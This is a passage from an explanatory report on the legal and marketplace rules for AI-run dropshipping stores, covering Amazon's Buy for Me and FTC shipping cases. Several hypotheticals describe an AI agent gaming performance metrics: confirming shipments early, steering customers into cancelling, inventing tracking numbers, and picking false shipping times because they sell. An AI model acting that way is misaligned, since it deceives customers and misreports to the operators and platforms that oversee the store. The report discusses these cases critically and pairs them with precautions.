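The misleading agent passed every check and kept its account in good standing, although it misled 100 of the store's 500 customers. Its supplier was nearly a week late with 60 lamps, but the agent confirmed each shipment as soon as the supplier printed a label. Amazon's late shipment rate uses the date the seller confirms shipment, and the tracking numbers became valid once the carrier scanned the parcels. Another 40 customers paid for a brass lamp and received a plastic one. Most of them grumbled or did nothing, and only four a month left bad feedback,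 made a claim or disputed the charge with their bank.

The honest agent fails twice. A wrong stock figure led it to sell six lamps that the supplier no longer had, all in the same week. It told the customers, cancelled and refunded them the same day, which the Rule allows. Then it entered the wrong carrier name for 30 parcels, and Amazon treats tracking as invalid when the name doesn't match the number. (A seller can correct such an entry before delivery, so an agent that checked its own work could have repaired the second failure.)

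Walmart and TikTok Shop would probably have detected the late lamp shipments. Walmart counts late handover to the carrier and missing scans against the seller, and TikTok Shop requires a carrier scan within two business days. Counting the 60 disguised delays along with the 10 admitted ones would bring the late shipment rate to 14%, well above both companies' limits. But a carrier scan would not reveal the plastic lamps.

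The cancellation rate is the measure most likely to lead an agent to act dishonestly. Once the store has cancelled two orders in a week, one more puts its Amazon rate over the limit, while a false shipping confirmation brings no penalty that day. Amazon and Walmart both exclude cancellations that the customer requests. An agent that can't get a lamp might therefore tell the customer, "If you cancel from your account, your refund will arrive sooner", so that a cancellation caused by its own stock failure doesn't count against the store.

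Amazon offers some sellers whose listings are close to being deactivated a five-question quiz on its late shipment policy, and passing can prevent the deactivation. A current AI model could presumably answer the questions without the operator reading the policy or changing how the store handles orders.

### Disputes and withheld money

Payment companies step in when a customer disputes a charge. A chargeback costs the store the $40 and usually a fee as well.

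The evidence a store needs depends on the complaint. If the customer says the goods never arrived, the store mainly needs proof of delivery to the customer's address. PayPal's Seller Protection programme covers some of these losses, but it requires valid proof of shipment or delivery and timely replies to PayPal's information requests. If the customer says the goods were not as described, a delivery scan is little help, and the store needs the listing as the customer saw it and some record of what the supplier packed.

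Visa and Mastercard also monitor both the number and the rate of merchants' disputes through their own programmes. A store with 500 orders a month could have a high dispute rate but too few disputes to reach the programmes' threshold. Its payment company can act earlier under its own contract, often by imposing a reserve, which is money it holds back for a time to cover later refunds and chargebacks. If the lamp store takes $20,000 in a month, a 10% reserve would be $2,000.

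A complete hold is much harder on a dropshipper. Under Walmart's *Suppression, pause, suspension and termination policy*, payments stop when the company suspends an account. If the store still has 250 unfilled orders, the operator needs $4,500 from another source to buy the lamps. The hold keeps money available for refunds and prevents sellers from profiting by taking payment and not filling orders. But if the operator can't find the money, orders that would have arrived late may never arrive.

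### When an AI agent is involved

PayPal says it judges the outcome of a transaction: whether the customer authorised the payment, whether the item arrived and whether the dispute qualifies. It "does not assess AI intent or behavior". PayPal wrote this for shops whose customers use AI agents to buy things, so applying it to an agent that sells is an inference. The inference is reasonable because eligibility depends on delivery, payment status and prompt replies, regardless of the shop's software.

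A payment company that judges sellers by outcomes doesn't have to work out what a model intended. But it may never learn of a false promise, for instance if the agent promised to ship within 48 hours, the order arrived three weeks later, and the customer didn't complain. Outcomes can also be misreported. PayPal warns that automated systems may file false claims of non-delivery in bulk, which could damage the record of a store that had shipped everything.

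The marketplace rules on dropshipping and performance described above are the same for a store run by an agent as for any other store. The seller is responsible for every order, even if someone else or an agent handled it. The marketplaces also provide some of the tools an agent would use. Walmart lets software mark orders as shipped and retrieve performance scores, and Amazon promotes automation for pricing and advertising. A platform's general terms may separately restrict automated access, so an operator should check them before connecting an agent to the account.

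### Stricter and looser than federal law

Marketplaces are stricter than the Rule about sourcing and speed. Amazon and Walmart want the store to own the goods first, which the Rule doesn't require. Walmart normally requires shipment within two operational days, while the Rule's default is 30 days. Walmart also cancels an order automatically if the seller hasn't marked it as shipped, with tracking, within four calendar days after the expected ship date. Under the Rule, the store could have kept the order open by sending a proper delay notice.

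The marketplaces are looser than the Rule on individual orders. Amazon tolerates 19 late shipments in 500, but the Rule has no such allowance. If the store missed its promised date on 19 lamps and sent no delay notices, it could face 19 violations, with a theoretical maximum penalty of just over $1 million, even though its account was in good standing. Amazon also measures lateness by when the seller confirms shipment, whereas the Rule goes by when the carrier receives the package. None of the four measures tests whether the store had a reasonable basis for its promise when it made the sale.

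Suspensions and legal penalties differ in who decides and what they must prove. Walmart reserves sole discretion to act and may withhold all of a seller's funds after a single violation of its shipping policy. TikTok Shop can issue violation points, remove selling access and refund customers itself, according to PPC Land's *TikTok Shop forces sellers to answer disputes in 24 hours* (2026). The FTC, by contrast, has to bring a case, and the seller can contest the evidence before a judge. A suspended operator still owes customers whatever the Rule requires. Losing one marketplace account doesn't stop the same agent from selling elsewhere the next day, but a court order can bind the operator on every site.

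## Selling goods the agent cannot obtain, and preorders it cannot fill

A listing without supply offers an item for sale when the store has no current evidence that a supplier will provide it at a price the store can pay. Many such listings do no harm, because nobody orders the item or it turns out to be available. They cause harm when a customer pays for an item, such as a $40 lamp, and the store can't get it.

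A listing can lack supply in three ways, and the agent should respond differently to each.

- Never confirmed. The agent imported the lamp from an open catalogue and published it, but no supplier has agreed to provide one. The agent should get a supplier confirmation before it takes anybody's money.
- Confirmed but out of date. On Monday the supplier wrote that it had 60 lamps at $18. On Friday the agent is still relying on that message, although other shops have been buying from the same supplier all week. The agent should ask again.
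- Known to be unavailable. The supplier has told the store that the lamp is sold out or discontinued, and the listing still takes orders. The agent should close the listing, or mark the lamp as out of stock and give a later shipping date if it has a basis for one.

How long a confirmation that goods are in stock stays useful depends on how fast they sell. If 3% of a supplier's items sell out each day and none are restocked, about 19% will be gone after a week. A store can also be told that an item is unavailable while its agent goes on selling it, for example if the supplier's notice goes to an inbox that the operator reads but the agent can't open.

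Sellers may be tempted to list sold-out goods because demand is high and competitors have dropped out. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the FTC sued two companies, QYK Brands and American Screening, that had failed to ship sanitiser, masks and other protective gear as promised. In both lawsuits, the FTC's core allegation was that the company had broken the Rule. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the FTC won both cases on summary judgment, which means the judges saw no factual dispute that needed a trial.

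### How sellers list goods they have no claim on

The most detailed research on listings without supply is about human sellers. Arunasalam and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "dropshipping no agreement" and collected 3,651 discussion threads from seven forums, including three in Turkish, Vietnamese or Indonesian. Two of the researchers read random samples of 210 threads at a time and labelled the methods, tools and harms discussed. They stopped after 1,050 threads, when they were no longer finding new themes.

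About 70% of the threads the researchers read involved discussion among abusive dropshippers, and about a quarter included sellers who said such dropshippers had sourced items from them without their knowledge. Neither figure measures how common the practice is, because the researchers sought it out. They also interviewed four sellers who store goods in Amazon's warehouses, one dropshipper who follows the rules, and one legal consultant. All five sellers said abusive dropshippers had sourced items from them, but the researchers recruited partly through people they already knew.

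An abusive dropshipper usually starts by looking for a "gap item", a product that is missing or expensive on one site and cheaper on another. In one of the study's examples, a seller on Amazon's US site offers a pet toy for $22 with free shipping to Canada, and the dropshipper lists it on the Canadian site for $40.

Software does much of the searching. The researchers installed one tool that its makers market for abusive dropshipping and traced how it works:

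1. The user enters a product category, and the tool collects the name and brand of each item it finds.
2. It removes brands that have complained about dropshippers before.
3. It records the price, the shipping cost and how much stock other sellers have.
4. If the user wants, it also removes trademarked brands, whose owners are more likely to complain.
5. It checks whether anybody already sells the item on the target site, and saves the results to a file.

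Unless the seller checks again, the stock figure in that file may be weeks old when a customer orders.

Abusive dropshippers also share lists of brands and products to sell. One spreadsheet contained 2,814 brands that users said they had sold without trouble. Another file, which the researchers analysed in detail, listed 4,411 items that a dropshipper could buy on Amazon's US site and sell on its Mexican one. The average purchase price, including shipping, was $21.40, and the average listing price was $43.70, or 104% higher. The example lamp, bought for $18 and listed at $40, has a slightly higher markup.

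The file dates from 2018 and 2019 and contains listing prices rather than completed sales, so it can't show what anyone earned or how many orders failed. It does help explain why people list so many goods they don't have, since the price difference averaged about $22 per item before selling fees and listing another item cost almost nothing.

Requiring proof of permission to sell doesn't always stop this, because some abusive dropshippers forge letters of authorisation. One interviewee reported a seller to a platform and was told that the seller had documents, although the manufacturer had confirmed that the interviewee was its only distributor in the region.

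The dropshipper has no claim on the first shop's stock, so it has to try others when that shop sells out. The study found that if none has the item, the dropshipper either stalls until stock appears or ignores the order. In one customer review quoted in the study, the buyer had waited two and a half months for a product that never arrived.

Delayed or neglected orders came up in between 26% and 50% of the threads and in most of the interviews. These figures don't measure how often orders were delayed or neglected. The interviewed sellers said the problem harms them too, because a customer who receives nothing may leave a bad rating on the product itself, which hurts the honest shop that makes it.

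None of the sellers in the study was an AI agent, but an agent with a browser could do all of this sourcing work around the clock. It could also check the source page seconds before accepting an order, which few people would do for thousands of listings. That would prevent many failures caused by old stock data, but it wouldn't reserve the lamp for the store, and another buyer could still get the last one before the store ordered it.

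### Sixteen unfilled orders in a hundred

Suppose a store has 1,000 listings and current supplier confirmations for 200 of them. It receives 100 orders, spread evenly over the listings, so 20 are for confirmed items and 80 for unconfirmed ones. Every confirmed item is available, but each unconfirmed item has a 20% chance of being gone. The store should then expect to be unable to fill

80 × 0.20 = 16 orders.

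The share of orders that fail equals the share placed for unconfirmed items multiplied by the chance that such an item is no longer available.

If the agent honestly cancels all 16, its cancellation rate is 16%, more than six times Amazon's limit of 2.5%. To stay under that limit with the same 200 confirmed items and the same 20% chance, the store could carry only 28 unconfirmed listings instead of 800.

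The financial incentive is the opposite. The next table is based on the assumptions that every item has the same prices as the lamp and that the extra listings bring in extra customers.

| | 200 confirmed listings | All 1,000 listings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders received | 20 | 100 |
| Orders filled | 20 | 84 |
| Earned at $22 an order | $440 | $1,848 |
| Orders the store can't fill | 0 | 16 |
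| Money owed back to customers | $0 | $640 |

Listing everything more than quadruples what the store earns, even if it refunds all 16 customers the same day. An agent instructed only to raise the bank balance would therefore list everything. A marketplace's cancellation limit discourages this, but a store with its own website has no such limit.

The 20% figure is invented, and a real store should use its own. To estimate it, an agent could ask suppliers about 50 randomly chosen unconfirmed items and count how many are no longer available.

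The even spread of orders is also unrealistic. Customers cluster on popular items, which other shops are also selling, so the number of failures could well be higher than 16. The operator can reduce failures by steering orders toward confirmed items. If the store advertises only those items, and they account for 60 of the 100 orders, the expected number of failures falls from 16 to 8.

Sixteen failures is also only an average. If items sell out independently of each other, most batches of 100 orders will contain between 9 and 23 failures. But if all 800 unconfirmed items come from one supplier and that supplier closes, all 80 orders for them fail.

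### Amazon's "Buy for Me"

In late 2025 the AI agent behind Amazon's new Buy for Me feature placed orders for goods that small shops had sold out of or stopped selling. The orders failed because somebody had listed the goods without arranging a supply, which is a familiar cause of failed orders.

As Amazon described the test at launch, a customer searching in its app sees some products from other companies' websites in a separate part of the results. If the customer taps "Buy for Me" and confirms the address, shipping fee and payment method, an AI agent completes the checkout on the other company's site with the customer's name, address and payment details. That company sends the order confirmation, delivers the goods, and handles returns and questions. Amazon said brands could choose whether to take part.

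Amazon's test began in April 2025, according to the technology news site GeekWire, and grew from 65,000 products to more than 500,000 by November. Amazon built the listings from public information on shops' websites, without asking many of the shops. Shops that objected had to send an email to opt out.

Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) is the fullest account of what happened to the merchants. Angie Chua had avoided selling on Amazon since she founded the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in 2016. In late December 2025 she noticed unusual orders from email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Many were for products that were out of stock or discontinued, including some she had removed from her site completely. She cancelled several orders and refunded the customers. One listing for a vinyl sticker had a photograph of trousers, which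 she has never sold.

Chua posted a video about it on Instagram, and other merchants searched Amazon for their own brands:

- Amanda Stewart, who founded the children's clothing company Mochi Kids, found her catalogue of 4,000 products there. She had already filled some of about 16 Buy for Me orders before she realised where they came from, and then began cancelling them. One of her wholesale partners, which forbids sales on Amazon, contacted her to ask why its goods were listed.
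- Emi Moon, who sells digital art, found her whole catalogue, including gift cards.
- Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, was able to use Buy for Me to buy an item from the wholesale part of her site. That part is behind a password and is open only to approved retailers.

Gorin's item was presumably in stock, but it wasn't for sale to the person ordering it, so a stock check alone wouldn't have caught the problem.

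The Virginia stationery supplier Hitchcock Paper received dozens of orders for a stress ball that it doesn't sell, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers after listing their products* (2026). In Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026), Sarah Burzio said her stationery business received a flurry of mysterious orders around Christmas. She didn't worry at first because she was gaining customers, but then people started complaining.

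Amazon replied that Shop Direct (the wider programme, which also links customers to other shops' sites) and Buy for Me were tests. It said they helped customers find products and brought small businesses extra sales, that it had received positive feedback, and that it promptly removed any business that asked to leave. It also said its system checks the merchant's website to confirm the item's price and availability. Amazon told merchants it might modify listings for display, but it denied generating AI images of their products.

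The stock check and the merchants' accounts may be consistent, because a check that was right for 99% of 500,000 products would still be wrong for 5,000. But the check clearly failed in some cases, and Modern Retail doesn't explain how an agent could order a product that the merchant had deleted.

Nobody has published the share of Buy for Me orders that failed. Chua's survey had 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed them without consent, and SiliconANGLE reported that more than 180 businesses had contacted her. Both figures count merchants who came forward after a viral video, and they concern listing without consent rather than failed orders.

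Morton's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* quotes an anonymous shop owner on Reddit who reported that 28% of Buy for Me orders ended in chargebacks. This is the most alarming figure but also the least reliable, because the owner had received only "a dozen or so" orders, so 28% is three or four of them. The owner also said that Amazon had listed the products at a markup, which conflicts with Amazon's statement that prices come from the merchant's site.

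### How Buy for Me compares with abusive dropshipping

Chua told Modern Retail that Amazon had "turned us into drop shippers for them, against our will". In this report's terms, Amazon was in the dropshipper's position and her shop was closer to an unwitting supplier.

| | Abusive dropshipping | Buy for Me |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the shop that ships | None | None with the merchants who complained |
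| Who places the order with that shop | The dropshipper, in the customer's name | Amazon's agent, in the customer's name |
| What the listing tells the customer | The dropshipper is the seller | The product comes from another store |
| Who profits from the sale | The dropshipper, through the markup | The shop, since Amazon says it takes no commission |
| Who handles returns | The dropshipper | The shop |

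The two cases are alike in the first two rows, and what those rows describe is enough to cause unfilled orders. In both cases, someone copies a product page, offers the product to the public, and finds out whether it exists after a customer has decided to buy.

Buy for Me differs from abusive dropshipping in ways that matter for judging honesty. An abusive dropshipper hides where the goods come from, while Amazon labelled the listings as coming from other stores, although several merchants thought shoppers could miss the difference. The dropshipper also holds the customer's money and gains by keeping it, whereas Buy for Me sent the payment details to the merchant's own checkout, so Amazon gained nothing directly from an order that nobody could fill. Amazon does benefit from keeping shoppers in its app, which PYMNTS's *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Catalog to Keep Shoppers Off AI Shopping Agents*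 (2026) gives as the reason the programme later expanded.

The arrangement also left Chua to deal with Amazon's errors. When Amazon listed something she couldn't supply, she had to arrange the refund and handle the complaint, even though she had never made the offer. When the lamp store lists something it can't get, its own operator has to do this.

It's unclear who would be responsible under the Rule. Under the FTC guide, the seller is whoever solicits the order, and Amazon wrote the listing. But the merchant's website accepted the order and payment. The guide doesn't discuss cases where one company makes the offer and another unknowingly takes the money.

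Amazon itself objected to the same treatment in November 2025, when it sued the AI company Perplexity to stop a browser agent from making purchases on Amazon. It cited security risks and a worse customer experience.

Agents that buy by visiting websites have had trouble elsewhere too. The Information reported that many sites blocked them as bots, that those that got through struggled to shop accurately, and that most other companies had abandoned the approach. Amazon kept Buy for Me, but in March 2026 it began letting merchants send their catalogue, prices and stock through the product feeds they already used, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Streamlines Direct Sales for Merchants*. By then Shop Direct as a whole covered more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants. *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026) reports that in November Amazon opened a free portal where US shoppers' searches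 can draw on catalogues that merchants have registered themselves.

A feed from the merchant addresses both complaints, because the merchant has consented to the listing and supplies current stock figures. It doesn't help merchants who haven't signed up. The lamp store has the same choice on a smaller scale. Its agent can guess at stock from a supplier's public product page, or it can use the supplier's own feed, which is closer to a confirmation.

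### Preorders and dry-testing

With a preorder, the customer pays knowing that the goods aren't available yet. Preorders are lawful, and they can be a sensible way for a small store to avoid buying 100 lamps that it can't sell.

The Rule still applies to preorders. A store may promise shipment in three months if it has a reasonable basis for that date. If an item is labelled "preorder" with no clear shipping date, the ordinary 30-day limit applies, which is probably much less time than the operator planned.

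Taking a small deposit instead of the full price doesn't postpone the deadline, because the time allowed under the Rule starts with a partial payment if that is all the store asked for. It also starts when a customer authorises a charge to an existing account. A store that takes card details now and plans to charge the card at shipment therefore has the same deadline as one that takes the $40 immediately, but it has no money to return if the lamp never comes.

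The FTC does allow one way of taking orders for a product that may never exist. In dry-testing, a company advertises a planned product to find out how many people want it before deciding whether to make it. In an advisory opinion to a publishing company, the FTC said that the company could do this if it met five conditions, which the guide summarises:

- The seller must not suggest that it will ship the product or that people who respond will receive it.
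- All promotional material must disclose the important facts, including that the product is only planned and may never ship.
- If the seller later drops any part of the promotion, it must tell the people who signed up within a reasonable time.
- If the seller hasn't decided to ship within a reasonable time, it must tell them so, let them cancel, and promptly refund anyone who has paid.
- The seller must not send a different product instead.

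If the seller misses any of these, the Rule applies.

An ordinary preorder page fails the first condition because "Preorder now, ships in October" states that the lamp will ship. A page that met the conditions would read something like "We are considering a brass version of this lamp. We may decide not to make it, and if so we will refund you." Few agents asked for a persuasive product page would write this unprompted.

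The store could also lose the protection of dry-testing through its chat window. A shopper who reads the careful page might ask when the lamp will arrive, and an agent trying to be helpful might answer, "Probably in October." That suggests the lamp will ship, so the store could lose the protection for that customer even though its page was accurate.

Marketplaces restrict preorders more than the Rule does. Under the ownership rules at Amazon and Walmart, a store can't use an ordinary listing to take money for lamps it hasn't bought yet. eBay's Australian ban on buying from another retailer also covers presales. A marketplace may make exceptions for particular products, so an operator should check before an agent posts any preorder.

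In effect, these sites allow preorders only for goods that the store has already bought and is waiting to receive. A store's own website has no such limit, so preorders that depend on a supplier the store hasn't paid are more likely to appear there.

Crowdfunding differs from a preorder because backers help pay for something that may never be finished. They may be promised the finished product as a reward, but an honest campaign makes the risk plain before they pay. A preorder customer is buying a product and can expect either the goods or a refund. Titling a page "Back our new lamp" doesn't change much if it also has a price, a checkout button and a shipping date. The dry-testing conditions suggest judging such a page by whether it led the customer to expect a lamp.

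### When the preorder money runs out

A store can fail to fill preorders even when its supplier has plenty of lamps. Suppose the agent takes 100 preorders at $40 each and collects $4,000. It spends $1,500 of that on the advertising that brought in the customers, leaving $2,500. If the supplier then raises its price from $18 to $28 per lamp, the order will cost $2,800, which is $300 more than the agent has left from the preorders.

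| | Supplier charges $18 | Supplier charges $28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash left after advertising | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Cost of shipping all 100 lamps | $1,800 ($700 left over) | $2,800 ($300 short) |
| Cost of refunding all 100 customers | $4,000 ($1,500 short) | $4,000 ($1,500 short) |

At the new price the store can afford neither the goods nor the refunds. But the bottom row is the same in both columns, because the store lost the ability to refund everyone when it spent customers' money on advertising. This didn't show at the original price because the store could still afford the goods. If the supplier had gone out of business instead of raising its price, the store would have been $1,500 short of full refunds, with no lamps to send.

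Sending lamps to some customers and refunding others doesn't reduce the shortfall, because a refund costs $40 and a lamp costs $28. Each cancellation therefore adds $12 to what the store must spend. If the price rise also delays the lamps and 20 customers choose to cancel, the store needs $3,040, and its shortfall grows from $300 to $540. An agent trying to protect the balance therefore has a reason to discourage cancellations when the Rule requires it to offer them.

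The cheapest honest solution is for the operator to add $300 and ship all 100 lamps. If the operator won't, the agent can buy 89 lamps for $2,492. In that case 11 customers get nothing, and the store has $8 left.

It could also sell more preorders, which is the most dangerous option because at first it appears to work. If advertising still costs $15 per order, each new preorder brings in $25 after advertising. Twelve bring in $300, exactly what the store still needs to ship the first 100 lamps. The first customers are happy, and the account shows no overdue orders. But the store now owes 12 more lamps, which will cost $336, and it has no money left. It needs 14 more preorders to pay for those. The shortfall grows with every round because each new order costs $43 to win and fill but brings in only $40.

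An agent could reach this point without planning a fraud. If it works on one overdue order at a time and compares the supplier's bill with the bank balance, each decision looks reasonable. The problem shows only when somebody adds up what the store owes all the customers still waiting.

The simplest protection is to keep preorder money where the agent can spend it only on the lamps or refunds. The operator would then pay the $1,500 for advertising from other funds. The venture would still lose $300 because of the supplier's price rise, but the operator would bear the loss, and the $4,000 would cover a lamp or a refund for every customer. A supplier confirmation that fixes the $18 price until the shipping date would prevent the loss, provided the supplier honours it.

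## False shipping times and false tracking

A store with a willing supplier and enough money can still mislead customers about when an order will ship, where the goods are, or what has happened to a parcel. The lamp store's agent makes four kinds of statement about these matters, and each needs different evidence.

| Subject | Example | False or baseless when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatch | "Ships in 48 hours" | The store has no good grounds to expect that a carrier will have the lamp within 48 hours |
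| Delivery | "Arrives by July 8" | The processing and transit times don't support the date |
| Location of the stock | "In stock at our Ohio warehouse" | The lamps are somewhere else, or the warehouse is the supplier's |
| Present status | "Your lamp has shipped" | The carrier doesn't have the lamp |

Statements about when an order will ship or arrive are forecasts, so a missed date doesn't prove the store misled anyone. If the supplier's warehouse floods on July 2, a 48-hour promise made on July 1 may still have had a reasonable basis. Statements about location and status describe the present, and the agent should be able to check them before making them.

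The Rule's deadlines apply to dispatch, but a delivery date usually implies a dispatch date. In its staff guide, the FTC asks sellers to have a reasonable basis for implied shipping statements as well as express ones. If parcels spend five days in transit, "arrives by July 8" implies that the carrier will have the lamp by July 3.

Delivery dates are also harder to support, because either the supplier or the carrier can be late. Suppose the supplier hands over 90% of lamps within two days and the carrier delivers 90% of parcels within five. An agent that adds the two times promises arrival in seven days. If the delays are independent, only 81% of lamps (0.9 × 0.9) will meet both times. Up to 19 customers in 100 could get their lamps late, although a quick carrier would make up for some slow handovers.

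Where the stock is held can affect the price as well as the delivery time. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that duties on low-value parcels from China have risen since the United States and the European Union ended their exemptions. A buyer who reads "ships from Ohio" has no reason to expect a customs charge.

### Four hard cases

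If 63 of the store's last 100 lamps shipped within 48 hours, "We ship in 48 hours most of the time" is literally true, but FTC staff treat it as a 48-hour promise to every customer. Even if the store sent the other 37 customers delay notices on time, it would lack a reasonable basis for the promise, because it knew that more than a third of its lamps would miss the deadline.

A customer who sees "In-stock items ship immediately" beside a "Buy" button will assume that it applies to the lamp, and the FTC guide puts the burden on the seller to say otherwise when the customer orders. That burden remains even though an operator might argue that the sentence promises nothing about the lamp, since a dropshipper has no stock of its own. An agent can check the supplier's feed at checkout and, if the lamp is unavailable, show "Our supplier is out of stock, ships by July 20" before taking payment, provided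 it has a basis for that date.

An agent can buy a shipping label before the goods exist. Suppose the supplier won't make the next batch of lamps until August, but the agent buys a label in July and marks the order as shipped. That status is false because no carrier has the lamp. The agent could truthfully write "We've created a label", but if it adds "and your lamp is on its way", the customer will reasonably believe that a parcel exists. An honest agent would tell the customer that the carrier doesn't have the lamp yet and give the date when the store expects to hand it over.

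Copying the supplier's estimate is harder to judge, because the estimate might be right. If the supplier's page gives a processing time of one to three working days, the agent could easily introduce two errors by writing "ships in 1–3 days". Without the word "working", a customer who orders on a Friday may expect the order to ship sooner than it will. The customer will also count from payment, although the supplier counts from when it receives the order.

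Accurately copying the shipping time from the supplier's page may not be enough, because a store can't reasonably keep relying on that page if its own shipping history contradicts it.

### How an agent comes to state a false time

The claim "ships in 48 hours" can end up on the lamp's page in several ways. The examples here are based on how store software and language models work, not on observed cases.

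| Source of the statement | What happens | A simple precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default template | The shop theme puts the line on every product page, and the agent never edits it | Leave the shipping line blank until somebody supplies a time for that product |
| Old supplier page | The time was right in March, but the supplier has since moved its warehouse | Date every estimate and remove it when it expires |
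| Guess | The agent has no shipping data and writes what similar pages usually contain | Let the agent insert only times from a stored record |
| Choice to raise sales | The agent has data showing five days but writes 48 hours because more people will buy | Keep the power to set shipping times away from the part of the system that sales figures reward |

A wrong shipping time in a template is easy to overlook because no one decided to promise it. The operator picked a theme, the agent filled in the product's name and price, and each could assume that the other had checked the shipping line. The error also spreads to every product in the store, so one wrong line can put a baseless promise on 1,000 pages.

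Guesses are a particular risk with language models because they can write a plausible shipping time as fluently as a correct one. For example, a customer might ask in the chat window, "Will it ship this week?" The supplier's feed returns an error, but the agent answers, "Yes, most orders go out within two days." The customer can't tell from the reply that it isn't based on data. An agent that can't reach the feed should tell the customer so.

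A store can also end up making a false promise without anyone choosing to deceive. Suppose the agent writes two versions of the lamp page and keeps whichever sells more. The version with no shipping time sells 20 lamps to 1,000 visitors. The version with "ships in 48 hours" sells 25, which earns the store another $110, so the agent keeps it. The agent never compares the claim with the shipping records, because the test measures only sales. After a few dozen such tests, the store's pages will tend to say whatever buyers like to read, whether or not it is true. The operator can prevent this by requiring every version to pass the same check against shipping records before any customer sees it.

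### Missing and invented tracking numbers

Tracking should let a customer check the store's statements against the carrier's. In their study of abusive dropshipping, Arunasalam and colleagues found that sellers often prevent this by withholding the tracking number or supplying a false one.

Withholding real tracking numbers came up in 26% to 50% of the forum threads in the study and in 51% to 75% of the interviews, which must mean four of the six interviewees. Sellers gave two reasons. The marketplace can use a real number to see that the parcel left from a different region than the seller's listed address, and may suspend the account. Customers may also become suspicious if they see that the parcel started in another country. One seller wrote that if customers learned where the products came from, "I'll lose credibility."

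Missing tracking is a reason to look more closely at a store, but it doesn't prove that the store is an abusive dropshipper. The researchers argue that honest sellers have no incentive to withhold tracking, but that seems too strong. A dropshipper with a proper supplier agreement might still want to hide a two-week delay, or the fact that an order ships from Shenzhen when the store's page mentions Ohio. The supplier may also just not have sent a tracking number.

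Some marketplaces require a tracking number, so sellers can't withhold one, and the study found sellers there supplying fake ones. Some of these numbers come from services that let the seller control the displayed status, including "delivered". Others are real numbers for strangers' parcels. The researchers also found software that suggests plausible-looking numbers for a given order. False numbers came up much less often than missing ones, in at most a quarter of the threads and with one interviewee, though the percentages again count discussions rather than parcels.

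The study quotes two customers who suspected they had bought from such sellers. One contacted the carrier, which confirmed that the tracking information was for a different address. The other's tracking page showed delivery to a letterbox, but the customer had no parcel. A genuine tracking number for somebody else's parcel is especially misleading because the scans are real, so it could count towards a marketplace's valid-tracking score even though the customer has received nothing. When a customer disputes a delivery, the store should ask the carrier for the delivery address as well as the status.

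An AI agent could produce a false tracking number without any special software. If the shop's system requires a tracking number to mark an order as shipped and the supplier hasn't sent one, an agent trying to finish the task might make up digits in the right format or copy the number from another order. The operator can prevent this by letting only the supplier's or carrier's system fill in the tracking field. The order then correctly shows as unshipped.

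### How the FTC proved that shipping promises were baseless

The FTC has enforced the Rule against both large fashion companies and small mask sellers. The table lists four cases that the companies settled, agreeing to pay without a trial on the allegations.

| Company | What it told buyers | What the FTC alleged about shipping | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion Nova (2020) | "2-Day Shipping", "Expect Your Items Quick!" | It regularly shipped late and didn't offer customers the choice to cancel | $9.3 million |
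| SuperGoodDeals (sued in 2020) | "Pay Today, Ships Tomorrow" | Protective equipment took weeks to ship | More than $145,000 |
| GOAT (2024) | Same-day shipping for "Instant" orders placed on weekday mornings | 37% of those orders shipped later than promised | $2,013,527 |
| Shein (2026) | Fast delivery | It broke its shipping promises | $100 million, which also settled other claims |

The most detailed public evidence comes from the case against GOAT, an online marketplace for sneakers and clothing. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) relies on a random sample of one million GOAT orders from July 2019 to August 2022. GOAT told buyers that Instant orders placed before 11 a.m. Pacific time on a weekday would ship the same day. In the sample, 63% of these orders did, and 37% shipped late. The FTC's press release applies the 37% figure to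 all Instant orders, but the complaint applies it only to those placed on weekday mornings.

GOAT charged buyers a $25 fee for next-day service on Instant orders, but more than 16% of those orders shipped on the second business day or later. For every 100 Instant orders, buyers paid at least $400 in fees for a service they didn't get.

GOAT advertised Instant products as already verified and ready to ship, but its own order data contradicted the shipping speed it promised. A dropshipper has less control over shipping because it depends on a supplier's warehouse, so it needs more evidence before it promises the same speed. The FTC also alleged that before October 2022 GOAT had no records of systems to ensure that it complied with the Rule. According to the FTC's court order, GOAT settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

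Automation played a part at GOAT, but the FTC didn't blame it for the late shipping. GOAT confirmed Instant orders automatically, whereas sellers using its slower service had 24 hours to confirm. Automatic confirmation removed a chance for someone to notice a problem, and it didn't make the warehouse any faster. An AI agent that accepts orders in seconds creates the same gap between accepting orders and shipping them if nothing limits how many it accepts.

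In the Fashion Nova case, the FTC alleged that the company for years clearly promised fast shipping and regularly failed to provide it. Many customers had paid extra for one- or two-day shipping, according to the law firm FKKS's *FTC gets record settlement for mail order rule violations*. The FTC had thousands of complaints from American customers and hundreds from Canada and more than 50 other countries. Its announcement gives no late-shipping rate and doesn't mention automation.

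Fashion Nova sent $7.04 million of the $9.3 million to the FTC for refunds and had to refund the other $2.26 million itself. Klein Moynihan Turco's *FTC to Pay Consumers for Retailer’s Alleged Mail Order Rule Violations* reports that in March 2021 the FTC announced payments of about $6.5 million to more than 500,000 people. The average payment was less than $13. The settlement also requires Fashion Nova to ship within one day when it gives no shipping date, while other sellers have 30 days.

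The difference between promised and actual shipping times was itself strong evidence against the pandemic sellers. According to LexBlog, SuperGoodDeals promised to ship the day after payment and then took weeks. The FTC says that the owner, Kevin Lipsitz, had to turn over more than $145,000 and accept a ban on selling protective equipment. In December 2024, the agency sent more than $114,000 to customers, more than four years after they had paid for urgently needed masks.

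The FTC sued three more sellers of protective equipment in August 2020. *FTC's Mail Order Rule Crackdown Continues* (Thompson, 2020) reports that one of them, Zaappaaz, "guaranteed" same-day shipping but took weeks. The FTC won this case, the mask case described earlier, because the company lacked a reasonable basis for its shipping promise and kept incomplete records. It also won its cases against American Screening and QYK Brands without a trial.

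Hey Dude Shoes agreed to pay $1.95 million in a smaller case over its shipping claims and its handling of reviews, according to FKKS's *Too good to be true marketer to pay almost 2 million*.

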